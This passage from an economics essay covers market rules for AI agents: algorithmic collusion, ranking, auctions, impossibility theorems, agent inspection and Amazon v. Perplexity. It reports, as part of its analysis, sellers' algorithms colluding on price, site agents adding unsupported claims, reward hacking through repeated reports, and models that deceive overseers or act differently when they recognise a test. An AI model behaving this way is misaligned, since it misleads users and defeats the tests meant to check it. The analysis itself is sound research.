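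False reports are harder to deal with. If a regulator discovers only one in 20 hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one has to be more than 20 times what the firm would lose by reporting it. Reducing the penalty for incidents that firms report themselves would encourage honest reporting, though it would also weaken their reason to prevent incidents.

The rule-maker can check some reports against other evidence. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent each have a record of the same sale, so a seller that reports a false price risks contradicting the buyer's record, unless one owner controls both agents. Hartline and colleagues suggest using cryptography to make a seller commit to the probability of charging each possible price, then prove that it drew the actual price from those probabilities. Neither method would reveal a seller's costs, which the rule-maker would still have to establish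 from invoices, wages and other evidence outside the log.

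## Rules for ranking, matching and setting prices

An audit can catch colluding sellers, but only after customers have paid inflated prices. A platform can act earlier, because it decides which offers buyers see and how prices are set.

### Ranking by price

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies two rules that give sellers more visibility when they cut prices. An earlier version (Johnson and colleagues, 2020) compares these rules to Amazon's "buy box", which shows one seller of a product unless the shopper clicks to see others. Price largely determines who gets the box, and the winner may receive 80% or more of the demand.

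Under the simpler rule, the platform shows shoppers only a fixed number of the lowest-priced sellers. If sellers compete, they cut prices to cost to avoid being hidden. Shoppers lose variety, because the hidden sellers may include the one they would have liked best. In the standard demand model that Johnson and colleagues use, shoppers still gain overall if the platform shows more than about 37% of sellers. But if there are four or more sellers and the platform shows only the cheapest one, the loss of variety outweighs the lower price.

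The simple rule works badly against patient cartels. Suppose a site shows one of four hotels each day, and a room costs any of them $40 to provide. The hotel on display sells five rooms at $90, and one more for each $10 it takes off the price. If all four charge $90 and the site picks one at random, each makes an average profit of $62.50 a day. A hotel that charges $89 gets the display and makes about $250 that day, but the others can then cut their prices to $40 and leave it with no profit. Colluding is more profitable for any hotel that values a dollar tomorrow at 75 cents or more today. Pricing software easily meets that condition, because it can respond within minutes. Under the simple rule, a cartel that survives charges slightly less, but shoppers end up worse off however many sellers the platform shows.

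Under the second rule, the cheapest seller gets the display and keeps it in later periods, as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is $50. A hotel that cuts its price to $50 sells nine rooms and earns $90 a day, and its rivals cannot take the display back because they would have to set a price below zero. Since $90 a day is more than a hotel's $62.50 share of the cartel's profit, each hotel wants to be the one that defects. The cartel cannot pay all four hotels enough to prevent this, because that would take $360 a day and the market can yield only $250. The hotels therefore undercut one another for the display until the price reaches cost, however patient they are.

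A platform could go further and give the display permanently to whichever hotel was cheapest on the first day. But then a more efficient hotel that opened later could never win it.

Johnson and colleagues tested both rules in 2020 on pairs of Q-learning sellers, running each setting 1,000 times. Without either rule, the sellers charged more than the competitive price. The table compares the results under each rule with the results under neither.

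| | Price, distinct products | Consumer surplus, distinct products | Price, similar products | Consumer surplus, similar products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | −7% | −7% | −8% | +35% |
| Rule with memory | −18% | +25% | −14% | +75% |

The results for the rule with memory come from its best settings, in which 96% or 99% of shoppers saw only one seller and the rest saw both. When every shopper saw only one, prices rose sharply, probably because the hidden seller sold nothing at any price and so could not learn that a lower price would help. A very large margin weakened the rule for a similar reason. Shoppers did much better when sellers kept track of who held the display, with consumer surplus rising by 50% for distinct products, so a platform should probably publish that information.

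The results also depended on how fast the sellers learned and how long they experimented. With distinct products, the rule with memory helped shoppers in about two-thirds of the settings tested, compared with about 14% for the simple rule. With three sellers, the rule with memory helped in 97.5% of settings and the simple rule in none. These sellers were much simpler than language models, which might respond differently.

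Showing more than one seller would reduce the loss of variety, but it also makes a cartel more stable, because a seller that breaks from it shares the display with rivals who can punish it. The *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023) gives a condition under which two displayed sellers would still price at cost. With the demand figures from the simulations for distinct products, the condition guarantees pricing at cost only with nearly 6,000 sellers in the market, although fewer might be enough in practice.

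eBay has faced the same choice between price and variety. Dinerstein, Einav and colleagues, in *Consumer Price Search and Platform Design in Internet Commerce*, used browsing data to study a major redesign of its product search. They estimated that retailers' margins were about 10% even on identical goods, which suggests that easy searching does not remove sellers' power over prices.

Sellers can also game a ranking. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make it easier to obscure prices. A hotel could advertise a room at $50 and add a $40 "resort fee" at checkout, so the platform should rank offers by the full amount the buyer will pay. *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2025) analyses a different problem, which arises when platforms rank sellers by past sales. A seller who also trades elsewhere then has a reason to shift sales to the platform to gain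 exposure there, for example by charging more on its own website. The ranking can therefore have the same effect as a contract that forbids the seller to charge less elsewhere.

### Ranking by delivery

A platform can see a seller's price before a sale, but it usually has to rely on what the seller says about quality. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI agents write the descriptions that other agents use to choose between them.

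The WildRegistry simulation replays 9,771 real search requests in a market of 100 websites. Each site has an agent that submits a short profile. A user's agent reads the profiles, chooses a few sites, receives documents from them and cites some of those documents in its answer. One site in ten can rewrite its profile between rounds, using only the record of its own requests and citations.

Over 60 days of requests, the sites that rewrote their profiles gained 48.6% more exposure in answers, while the quality of site selection fell by 1.25 points out of 100. Some sites had added claims their documents did not support, and these sites displaced better sources. The profiles then almost stopped changing, so the market did not correct itself.

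Guo and colleagues' remedy, Delivery-Evidence Credit, works in two steps:

1. **Credit:** Before the user's agent chooses, the platform looks for similar past requests. If an answer cited a site's documents and they are relevant to the new request, the platform attaches that example to the site's profile.
2. **Withhold:** After the initial choice, the platform removes a site if it has changed its original profile and agents have chosen it at least twice for similar requests without ever citing it. The platform can give one freed place to the next candidate with a past citation.

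A user's agent chose Academia.edu for a request about the history of golf tourism in Spain, after the site had rewritten its profile to mention more topics. Agents had repeatedly chosen the site for similar requests without using its documents. The platform replaced Academia.edu with the Guardian, which had supplied a useful article on golf courses in Spain, and the selection score for that request rose from 75.7 to 81.9.

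| | Selection quality | Exposure of rewriting sites | "Welfare gain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profiles | 51.91 | 5.11 | 0 |
| Rewriting allowed | 50.66 | 7.60 | 0 |
| Rewriting, with Withhold only | 50.87 | 7.14 | −0.02 |
| Rewriting, with Credit only | 52.06 | 6.36 | +0.78 |
| Rewriting, with both | 52.80 | 7.34 | +2.01 |

Credit accounted for most of the improvement. Withhold could remove a poor choice, but without Credit the platform had little evidence for choosing a better one. With both steps, the share of unsupported claims in profiles was 43.8% lower at the end than with rewriting alone. Sites still sought exposure, but making claims they could support now got them more of it.

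The "welfare gain" of 2.01 includes the exposure of the sites that rewrote their profiles. Guo and colleagues convert exposure into quality at a rate that makes the first two rows equal, which here is about 0.5 points of quality per point of exposure. Under this formula, the sites' gains fully offset the original harm to users. But each answer has a fixed amount of exposure, so those sites gained at the expense of others. On selection quality alone, users ended up 2.14 points better off than with unchecked rewriting and 0.89 points better off than with fixed profiles. The documents in the final answers improved by only 0.24 points over fixed profiles.

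Two further 60-day runs gave smaller welfare gains of 1.31 and 1.58. An AI model graded the documents' relevance, so the simulation provides no direct evidence that people found the answers more useful.

Delivery records raise the same difficulty for new sites as ratings do, because new sites have no past citations to attach. How the platform uses the records also matters. When the researchers ranked sites by a standard reputation score built from the same history, selection quality was 2.24 points lower than with unchecked rewriting. A single score hides differences between topics, such as when a site is excellent on golf courses but useless on tax law.

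### First offers and races for speed

Neither kind of ranking helps much if a buyer's agent accepts the first offer it receives. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, customers' agents search for businesses such as restaurants and building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The best models came close to the highest possible consumer surplus, but only when search worked ideally, and results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering better quality.

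In a market where AI assistants favour the first proposal they receive, a restaurant would do better to buy faster software than to improve its food. The marketplace could remove that incentive by collecting proposals for a minute and delivering them together in random order. An assistant might still favour the first proposal on the list, but restaurants couldn't get that position by responding faster.

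Stock markets have a similar problem. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a dealer offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01, and news raises their value to $10.10. The first trader to accept the old price gains $90 at the dealer's expense, so traders spend money to be a fraction of a second faster. The dealer has to recover such losses by charging other customers more. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), who found that the prices of related assets don't move together over intervals of a few milliseconds. This creates opportunities for profit, and competition makes traders race faster for them but doesn't remove them.

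Budish and his co-authors proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and then trades them all at one price, so the order of arrival within the interval doesn't matter. Suppose the interval is 100 milliseconds, and a fast trader reacts to news in one millisecond and the dealer in two. The trader can buy at the dealer's old offer before the dealer withdraws it only if the news breaks between one and two milliseconds before the interval ends, which happens 1% of the time. Even then, other fast traders can bid for the same shares, which pushes the price towards $10.10, so the dealer receives most of the new value.

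A speed bump is a short delay that the exchange adds to incoming orders. If it delays every message equally, the fastest trader's order still arrives first. To protect dealers, the exchange has to delay orders that accept a posted price while letting dealers cancel their offers immediately. The disadvantage for ordinary investors is that an offer may be gone by the time their order arrives.

Trading conditions improved after the US market access rule slowed orders slightly, which is indirect evidence that slowing orders can help. But the rule also changed who controlled the checks on orders, so its results are not a test of speed bumps or batch auctions.

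The same race could spread to everyday bargaining. Tomašev and colleagues think people may want their assistants to negotiate ever faster to get the best deals, which they call "high-frequency negotiation". If a booking site compared offers once a minute, assistants would gain little from using computing power to reply in milliseconds.

### Auctions with bidders that learn

The highest bidder pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), by Banchio and Skrzypacz, compares how Q-learning bidders behave in each. The bidders settled on lower bids in first-price auctions than in second-price ones.

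This contradicts the usual theory of collusion, which predicts that bidders who take turns to win will find it easier to collude in second-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to how the programs learn.

Suppose two bidders each value an item at $1, bid in steps of five cents, and have both drifted down to 30 cents. In a first-price auction, a bidder that tries 35 cents wins and gains 65 cents, while one that tries 80 cents gains only 20. The bidder learns to bid just above its rival, and the two can easily return to low bids. In a second-price auction, the winner pays its rival's bid, so bids of 35 and 80 cents both win at 30 cents and gain 70. The bidder may therefore settle on 80 cents, and its rival then has to bid more than that to win, so bids tend to end up near the competitive level.

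Later studies suggest that this result is fragile. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that the collusion depended on the programs' starting values, which were so optimistic that every bid initially looked better than it was. The seller's revenue recovered when the bidders used different settings or when there were more bidders. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) finds that the choice between first- and second-price auctions made almost no difference with basic Q-learning bidders. Second-price auctions raised more money with two other kinds of learning program, but first-price auctions raised more with programs that pace their spending to fit a budget.

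A rule-maker therefore needs to know what software the bidders use before choosing an auction format, and the bidders may change that software afterwards. Attracting more bidders looks like a safer way to raise revenue, since the number of bidders mattered more than the format in the basic experiments.

Higher revenue isn't always better for people, though. When sellers bid for the top place in a shopping site's search results, they may pass the cost on to shoppers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated two Q-learning sellers that chose both a price and an advertising bid. When looking far down the list took shoppers a lot of effort, the sellers learned to keep their bids low, and their prices fell below the competitive level, which was high because competing sellers would have spent so much on advertising.

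Zhao and Berman also examined more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon. As search costs rose, the link between algorithm use and prices shifted towards lower prices, as the simulation predicted. This is a correlation, and they had to estimate both search costs and algorithm use. In the simulation, raising the minimum advertising bid did not help the platform, because sellers then coordinated on even lower bids. A higher commission on sales recovered some of the lost revenue and still left sellers and shoppers better off.

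### Auctions with equal budgets

Ordinary auctions favour people with more money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, data or priority in a queue. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. An allocation passes his "envy test" if nobody would rather have someone else's goods and leftover currency than their own.

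Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and need a room on the same night. One room is near the beach and the other is near the station.

| | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Beach room | 70 credits | 60 credits |
| Station room | 30 credits | 40 credits |

If nobody else wants the station room, it costs nothing. Ben stops bidding for the beach room at 20 credits, because above that price he prefers the free station room. Ana gets the beach room for 21 and has 79 credits left, while Ben gets the station room and keeps all 100. Neither would swap, so the result passes the test. In an auction for dollars, the beach room might have gone to Ben just because he was richer.

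Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even when agents have equal budgets, a more capable one may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it wins. People may not notice when this happens. Chen and colleagues cite Project Deal, a trial in which a smaller Claude model, Haiku, sold a bike for $38 and a larger one, Opus, sold the same bike for $65. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 out of 7.

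The agents also need to know what their users want. In Project Swap, another trial that Chen and colleagues cite, agents traded books for 201 people. By the participants' own rankings, the results scored 0.55 out of a possible 0.89, and 85% of the shortfall came from agents misrepresenting what people wanted. If Ana's agent had wrongly valued the beach room at 45 credits, it would have stopped bidding at 15, and Ben would have won the room that Ana wanted more.

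Some people have no agent or don't want one, so the market would need another way to take account of them. Equal budgets also don't reflect differences in people's needs. A wheelchair user who can stay in only one of ten hotels may have to spend far more credits than someone who can stay in any of them.

If people may sell their credits, rich users will buy them and the budgets won't stay equal, but a ban on sales leaves someone who needs food more than computing power with the wrong kind of help. A fair division can also reduce the total benefit, a loss economists call the "price of fairness", and people in different cultures disagree about how much of it to accept.

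### Testing the market as well as the agents

In most financial AI research, researchers train an agent, put it in a market with fixed rules and report how much it earned. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should also design and test the rules, because a market's payoffs are the rewards its agents learn from. For example, agents that learn in a market that rewards speed will learn to act quickly.

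They write the designer's problem as:

max over θ of *J*(θ, π\*(θ)), subject to *U*ₕ(θ, π\*(θ)) ≥ *Ū*ₕ for every person *h*

Here θ is the set of rules, π\*(θ) is how people and agents end up behaving under them, and *J* is the goal for the whole market, such as accurate prices at a reasonable cost. The constraint requires each person's outcome, *U*ₕ, to be at least a reference level, *Ū*ₕ, such as what that person gets in the existing market. It is stricter than a participation constraint, because someone who loses from a change may still take part if they have no better alternative.

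Chen and colleagues simulated a prediction market in which traders bet on when datasets would be released. The researchers published their own predictions before running the simulation. A sponsor divided a fixed budget between gathering news, keeping money available for trades and checking the final outcomes. Designing these three functions together led to a score 79% higher on the market's goal than tuning each one separately.

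The order of improvements also changed their apparent value. Making it as easy as possible to trade added 0.37 to the score if the designers did it first, but nothing if they did it last. Better information added 0.09 if it came first and 0.33 if it came last, probably because news is of little use to traders who can't act on it. A platform that tests one rule at a time could therefore reject a useful change because another part of the market was holding it back. The researchers had expected a large benefit from designing the news gathering and the outcome checks together, but did not find one.

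They also compared two ways of paying the agent that gathered news. When the market paid for each report, the agent submitted many repeats, and the number of bets settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated market. Paying only for new evidence prevented this. But in six runs where Claude models traded on the news, that rule also increased the advantage of having a better agent. People represented by the stronger model, Sonnet, earned 12.5 units more simulated profit per run than those represented by Haiku, compared with 2.9 units more when the market paid for every report. In these runs, a designer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the rule that did more for people with better agents. Six runs are too few to measure the gap precisely, and the simulation was not modelled on any existing market.

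## What no set of rules can guarantee

Economists have proved that no set of market rules can achieve certain goals. The proofs depend on assumptions about the participants, and AI agents may not satisfy all of them.

### Worthwhile deals that fall through

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller and one buyer bargaining over a single object. They made these assumptions:

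- Each trader knows their own value for the object and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of their own.
- Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both traders care only about their expected gain, and either can walk away after learning their own value.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

Under these conditions, no rules have an equilibrium in which the traders make a deal exactly when the buyer values the object more.

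Suppose each trader's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two prices. In one equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. They therefore trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.6, the buyer offers 0.617, the seller asks for 0.65, and they miss a trade that would have gained them 0.2 in total.

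Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rules do better on average in this case. The expected gain under these rules is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 expected if every worthwhile deal went through.

Paying traders to be honest is expensive. A scheme could charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither trader could then improve their own price by lying. But in the example the buyer would pay 0.6 and the seller would receive 0.8, so someone else would have to supply the other 0.2. The subsidy would average 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no fully efficient scheme can work with a smaller average subsidy.

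Relaxing an assumption can make full efficiency possible. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," JET 1983* show that full efficiency is also possible in the 0-to-1 example if each trader starts with half of the object. Neither then knows whether they will buy or sell, so the temptations to overstate and understate their value cancel out. The efficiency loss also shrinks in markets with many buyers and sellers.

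For two traders, the loss can be much larger than 16%. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best scheme always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. But finding that scheme requires knowing exactly how likely each value is. Under a simpler rule, a coin toss decides which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This rule captures 75% of the possible gains in the 0-to-1 example, but its exact worst case is still unknown, according to *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026).

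These results also assume that traders play an equilibrium, which AI agents may not do. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, considers traders who reason only one or two steps ahead, as many people do in experiments. A one-step trader expects the other side to name a random price, and a two-step trader expects to face a one-step trader. The table applies his results to the halfway-price rule.

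| Traders | Gap in values needed for a deal | Chance of a deal | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1/2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 28% | 84% |
| Two-step | 1/6 | 35% | 93% |

The two-step traders do better than the theorem allows because they wrongly expect a tough opponent and so make more generous offers. A market of AI agents could also land above or below 84%. But I don't expect generous mistakes to last, because a principal could gain by switching to an agent that bargains harder.

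### Votes

Members of a marketplace might vote on how it should rank offers. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, some voter can sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly, unless one voter always decides the result. This is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as Garrido-Merchán states it, and it applies to every deterministic voting rule without payments.

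Suppose nine members choose between ranking by price, by quality and by delivery time, and the option with the most votes wins.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | price | quality | delivery |
| 3 | quality | price | delivery |
| 2 | delivery | quality | price |

If everyone votes honestly, price wins with four votes. But if the two members who prefer delivery vote for quality, quality wins with five, and they avoid price, their last choice.

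The theorem does not apply if a marketplace offers only two options, or if it draws one ballot at random and adopts that ballot's first choice. In the example, the random draw would pick delivery two times in nine, although seven of the nine members like it least.

The theorem applies no matter who votes, so it covers AI agents too. Agents may even make dishonest voting more common. A person rarely knows enough about other ballots to vote tactically, but an agent could forecast them and work out which false ballot would be most useful. Garrido-Merchán notes that developers face a related problem when they train a model on several people's rankings of its outputs, because someone who knows how the developer combines the rankings can misreport their own to shift the result.

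### False names

Payments are another way around the voting theorem. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction allocates the goods to maximise the total value bidders report, and charges each winner for the harm its presence causes the others. Honest bidding is then a dominant strategy, as long as each bidder uses only one name.

Suppose two items are for sale and two bidders each want only the pair. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10, and bidder 2 values it at 8. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins and pays 8, which is the value bidder 2 loses because bidder 1 took part.

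Now bidder 2 opens two accounts, X and Y, and each bids 10 for a different item. Their bids total 20, so each wins its item. Without X, the other bidders could have got at most 10 in total value, whether bidder 1 won the pair or Y won its item. With X present, they still get 10, all of it Y's. So X appears to harm nobody and pays nothing, and the same goes for Y. Bidder 2 gets the pair free, the seller loses 8 in revenue, and total surplus falls from 10 to 8.

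When bidders can bid on combinations of goods and use several names, no auction, including VCG, can both give the goods to those who value them most and make honest bidding under one name everyone's dominant strategy. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) proved this in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*.

The VCG auction is safe if an extra bidder adds less to total surplus the more bidders there already are. This condition holds, for example, when the items are identical and each one is worth no more to a buyer than the last. The condition can fail when goods are worth more together, such as a flight and a hotel room for the same trip.

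False names can also be risky to use. If a genuine third bidder in the example offered 9 for X's item, bidder 2, bidding as X, would have to pay 9 for a pair worth 8 to it. An AI agent with good forecasts of rival bids could avoid many such mistakes. Identity checks would catch one owner using two names, but not two real owners who agreed to place the same bids and share the winnings. Yokoo and colleagues describe false-name bidding as a restricted form of collusion.

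### Good rules with bad equilibria

The same rules can have both a good equilibrium and a terrible one. In the halfway-price game, suppose the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always offers 0. To trade, the buyer would have to offer 1, and the object is worth no more than that to them, or the seller would have to accept 0. Neither gains by changing alone, so they never trade, even though these rules can capture 84% of the possible gains.

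Eric Maskin asked when a rule-maker can eliminate the bad equilibria if the participants know one another's preferences but the rule-maker does not. He proved that this is possible only if the rule-maker's goal is "monotonic", meaning that an outcome that is right in one situation remains right in any other where nobody has come to prefer something else to it. With at least three participants, monotonicity is enough if the goal also accepts any outcome that all but one of them rank first.

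King Solomon's goal of giving a baby to its real mother violates monotonicity. Suppose the false claimant would rather see the baby cut in half than given to her rival, while the real mother would rather give the baby up than see it harmed. If Anna is the mother, she should get the baby. If Beth is the mother, getting the baby is still Anna's first choice, and Beth objects to that outcome less than she would if she were the false claimant. Monotonicity therefore requires that Anna still get the baby, even though Beth is the mother. Without payments or some other addition, any rules that gave the baby to the real mother in one equilibrium would also have an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

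Even a unique equilibrium does not guarantee good behaviour. Crawford quotes Maskin's argument that a designer can often choose a game with only one equilibrium, but replies that people in experiments often fail to play it at first. AI agents may also fail to play the equilibrium when a market is new to them.

In some markets, though, even the worst equilibrium is tolerable. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes *x* hours when a share *x* of drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the average trip lasts an hour. If half the drivers used each road, the average would be 45 minutes. Garrido-Merchán cites a proof that when drivers each choose their own fastest route, the average trip takes at most a third longer than under the best plan, in any network where delays rise linearly with traffic. The limit also applies to the average result of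 no-regret learners, which include many simple learning agents but not agents like the colluding sellers in Lee's experiment.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* imagines AI reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and people end up unable to eat while tables stand empty. The paper argues that once a market reaches such a state, habits and shared infrastructure can make it hard to leave. Small details of a launch, such as timing and interface, may decide whether the market reaches that state. A popular model's default behaviour could have a similar effect, because thousands of agents might adopt it at once.

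### Rewarding what the market can measure

A market can reward only observable behaviour. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A strong reward for the easily measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, so a weak reward or a flat wage can produce better work overall. Their argument holds only if the tasks compete for the worker's effort.

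Suppose a booking agent has eight seconds of computing time for each trip. It can use them to find a lower price or to check the cancellation terms. The benefit of each task to the traveller, in dollars, is the square root of the seconds spent on it. Spending four seconds on each gives $2 + $2 = $4, while spending all eight on price gives $2.83.

In this example, if the site pays the agent's supplier even a tiny bonus for low prices, the supplier does best by spending all eight seconds on price, which harms the traveller. Under a flat payment, the supplier has no reason to neglect the cancellation terms, and the traveller can get the full $4.

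The problem is smaller when computing is cheap, because the agent can run for eight more seconds at almost no expense and do both tasks thoroughly. But a supplier that trains its agents on the bonus may produce agents that never learn to check the terms, however much time they have. A single task can also go wrong if performance is measured poorly. For example, Chen and colleagues' simulated market paid for each news report and received repeats. Garrido-Merchán treats such "reward hacking", in which an agent raises its score without doing what the designer wanted, as a failure of incentive compatibility.

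Random checks of the unmeasured task would help. A site could run a copy of the agent on sample bookings and grade how well it reads the cancellation terms. But any standard sample leaves some things out, and suppliers would have a reason to train their agents to do well on the sample.

### Fixing one fault at a time

Most markets have several faults at once. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for an efficient outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Economists call this the theory of the second best.

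Suppose one company sells an agent that sends advertisements. At a price of *P* dollars, 100 − *P* people buy it, and serving each customer costs $20. Each customer's agent also wastes $50 of other people's time. The market has two faults, a monopoly and an externality. The rule-maker could let in competitors, charge sellers a $50 fee per customer, or do both. The table shows total surplus, counting the fee revenue and subtracting the value of the wasted time.

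| | No fee | $50 fee |
|---|---|---|
| One seller | $400 | $337.50 |
| Many competing sellers | −$800 | $450 |

Competition alone makes things worse, because it cuts the price from $60 to $20 and doubles the number of agents sending advertisements. The fee alone also makes things worse, because it cuts the monopolist's customers from 40 to 15, when 30 would be best. Together, the two changes produce the best result.

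Danish concrete prices may have risen for a similar reason, because publishing them gave buyers information they had lacked but still left the market with only a few large producers.

AI agents add new faults to a market, and some of these may offset existing ones. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which AI shoppers' mistakes change demand and lead sellers to charge less, so consumers can end up better off despite the mistakes. A rule that made the shoppers more accurate could then raise prices. Faults may still be worth fixing, but rule-makers should test changes in combination, including those that look harmful on their own.

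### Inspecting the agents

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem depends on traders being unable to prove what an object is worth to them. Someone could copy an AI agent and test it, which isn't possible with a person's private thoughts. A neutral tester might offer a copy of the buyer's agent every price from $0 to $100 and record where it stopped buying. After doing the same for the seller's agent, the tester could arrange a deal whenever the buyer's limit was higher, at a price halfway between the two limits. If the limits were the principals' true values, no worthwhile deal would be lost.

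This would require several things:

1. **A faithful copy.** The copy needs the same model, instructions, memory and tools as the agent that trades. Rauba and colleagues point out that an agent's context (the information it is working from) is normally hidden from others, that its billions of parameters are hard to interpret, and that it may not reveal its reasoning.
2. **The same behaviour in tests and in trading.** Rauba and colleagues cite evidence of models deceiving people under oversight, so an agent that recognised a test might act differently in it.
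3. **A discreet tester.** A seller that learned the buyer's limit could charge exactly that amount.
4. **Willing principals.** Buyers with low limits would gladly prove them to get a lower price. Sellers might then assume that anyone who refused had a high limit, which would put pressure on other buyers to agree. Testing could therefore spread without a legal requirement, at the expense of people who value their privacy.

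Even a perfect test would reveal only the agent's limit, which the principal chooses, so the theorem would then apply to the principals. Suppose the buyer's value is $80 and the seller's is $60, and each principal knows only that the other's value is somewhere between $0 and $100. If the tester sets the price halfway between the agents' limits, the principals are playing the halfway-price game again. In the equilibrium described earlier, the buyer sets a limit of $61.67 and the seller $65, so they don't trade and the $20 gain is lost, even though both agents pass the test and follow their instructions.

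Inspecting agents could even make bargaining tougher. Hadfield and Koh recall Thomas Schelling's point that people can gain by delegating to someone less eager for a deal. A buyer whose agent provably never pays more than $50 has a strong position against a seller who would accept $45. If both sides build stubborn agents, they lose deals that people would have made. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which principals choose their agents' preferences to gain a bargaining advantage.

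The agent also has no information about the principal's other options, future plans or private agreements with competitors unless the principal discloses them. Some preferences are hard to convey even to one's own agent. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population for a good match for their users. If a match depends on enough qualities, small errors in how the clones represent people leave users worse off than if they had met just two candidates in person.

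Inspection is more useful when the private information is about the software. An automated translation company's costs are largely computing, which a platform could measure. Suppose the platform verifies that a job costs $3 to run and sets the price at $3. Every buyer who values the translation at more than $3 buys it, and the platform never needs to know what it is worth to them. Verifying one side's information is therefore enough to avoid the theorem's result. But the seller makes no profit and cannot recover its development costs, so it may leave unless buyers also pay something like a subscription, which would deter some of them.

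Agents that can read each other's code can also make promises that people can't. Hadfield and Koh cite Moshe Tennenholtz's (2004) work on "program equilibrium", in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. In the booking game, a principal could submit an agent that queues if the other agent's program is identical to its own and floods otherwise. If both principals submit it, both agents queue and each gets 3. A principal who switched to a program that always floods would get 2, so neither gains by switching and the site doesn't need to impose a charge.

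Two programs that always flood are also an equilibrium, so the principals could get stuck there. Sellers could use the same method to collude, with programs that keep prices high only if a rival's code contains the same commitment. A platform that lets agents inspect one another would therefore have to decide which agents may do so. It might allow it for buyers queuing for rooms but not for hotels setting prices.

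## Who makes the rules, and who can avoid or influence them

The case for changing a market's rules assumes that the rule-maker wants people to benefit, can make participants obey, and knows enough to choose good rules. Online shops make many of the rules that AI agents face today, and they choose them for their own reasons.

### What a platform earns

The operator of a shopping site earns commissions, sells advertising and may offer its own AI agent. An outside agent can bring in commissions, but it doesn't look at advertisements and it competes with any agent the site offers.

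Suppose a kettle seller pays a site $5 in commission and $3 for advertising on each sale. A shopper then uses an outside agent, which ignores the advertising and saves the shopper $4 worth of time. The seller saves the $3 for advertising, and the site loses it. The three together would gain $4, but the site does better by blocking the agent.

If the shopper paid the site a $3 access fee, the site would lose nothing and the shopper would still be $1 better off. A site that refuses such a fee must have another reason for blocking the agent. It may fear fraud, or it may want the shopper to use the site's own agent.

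### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of each page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents off Amazon at Amazon's request, but let them back on when it released Comet. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered a temporary ban under anti-hacking laws, but an appeals court soon put the ban on hold.

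The appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the court that hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. On the facts presented, it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, and the assistant was the user's tool. The court limited its ruling to those facts and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

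Amazon had argued that the assistant created security risks and might not choose the best price, product or delivery method. The court called the evidence for this weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

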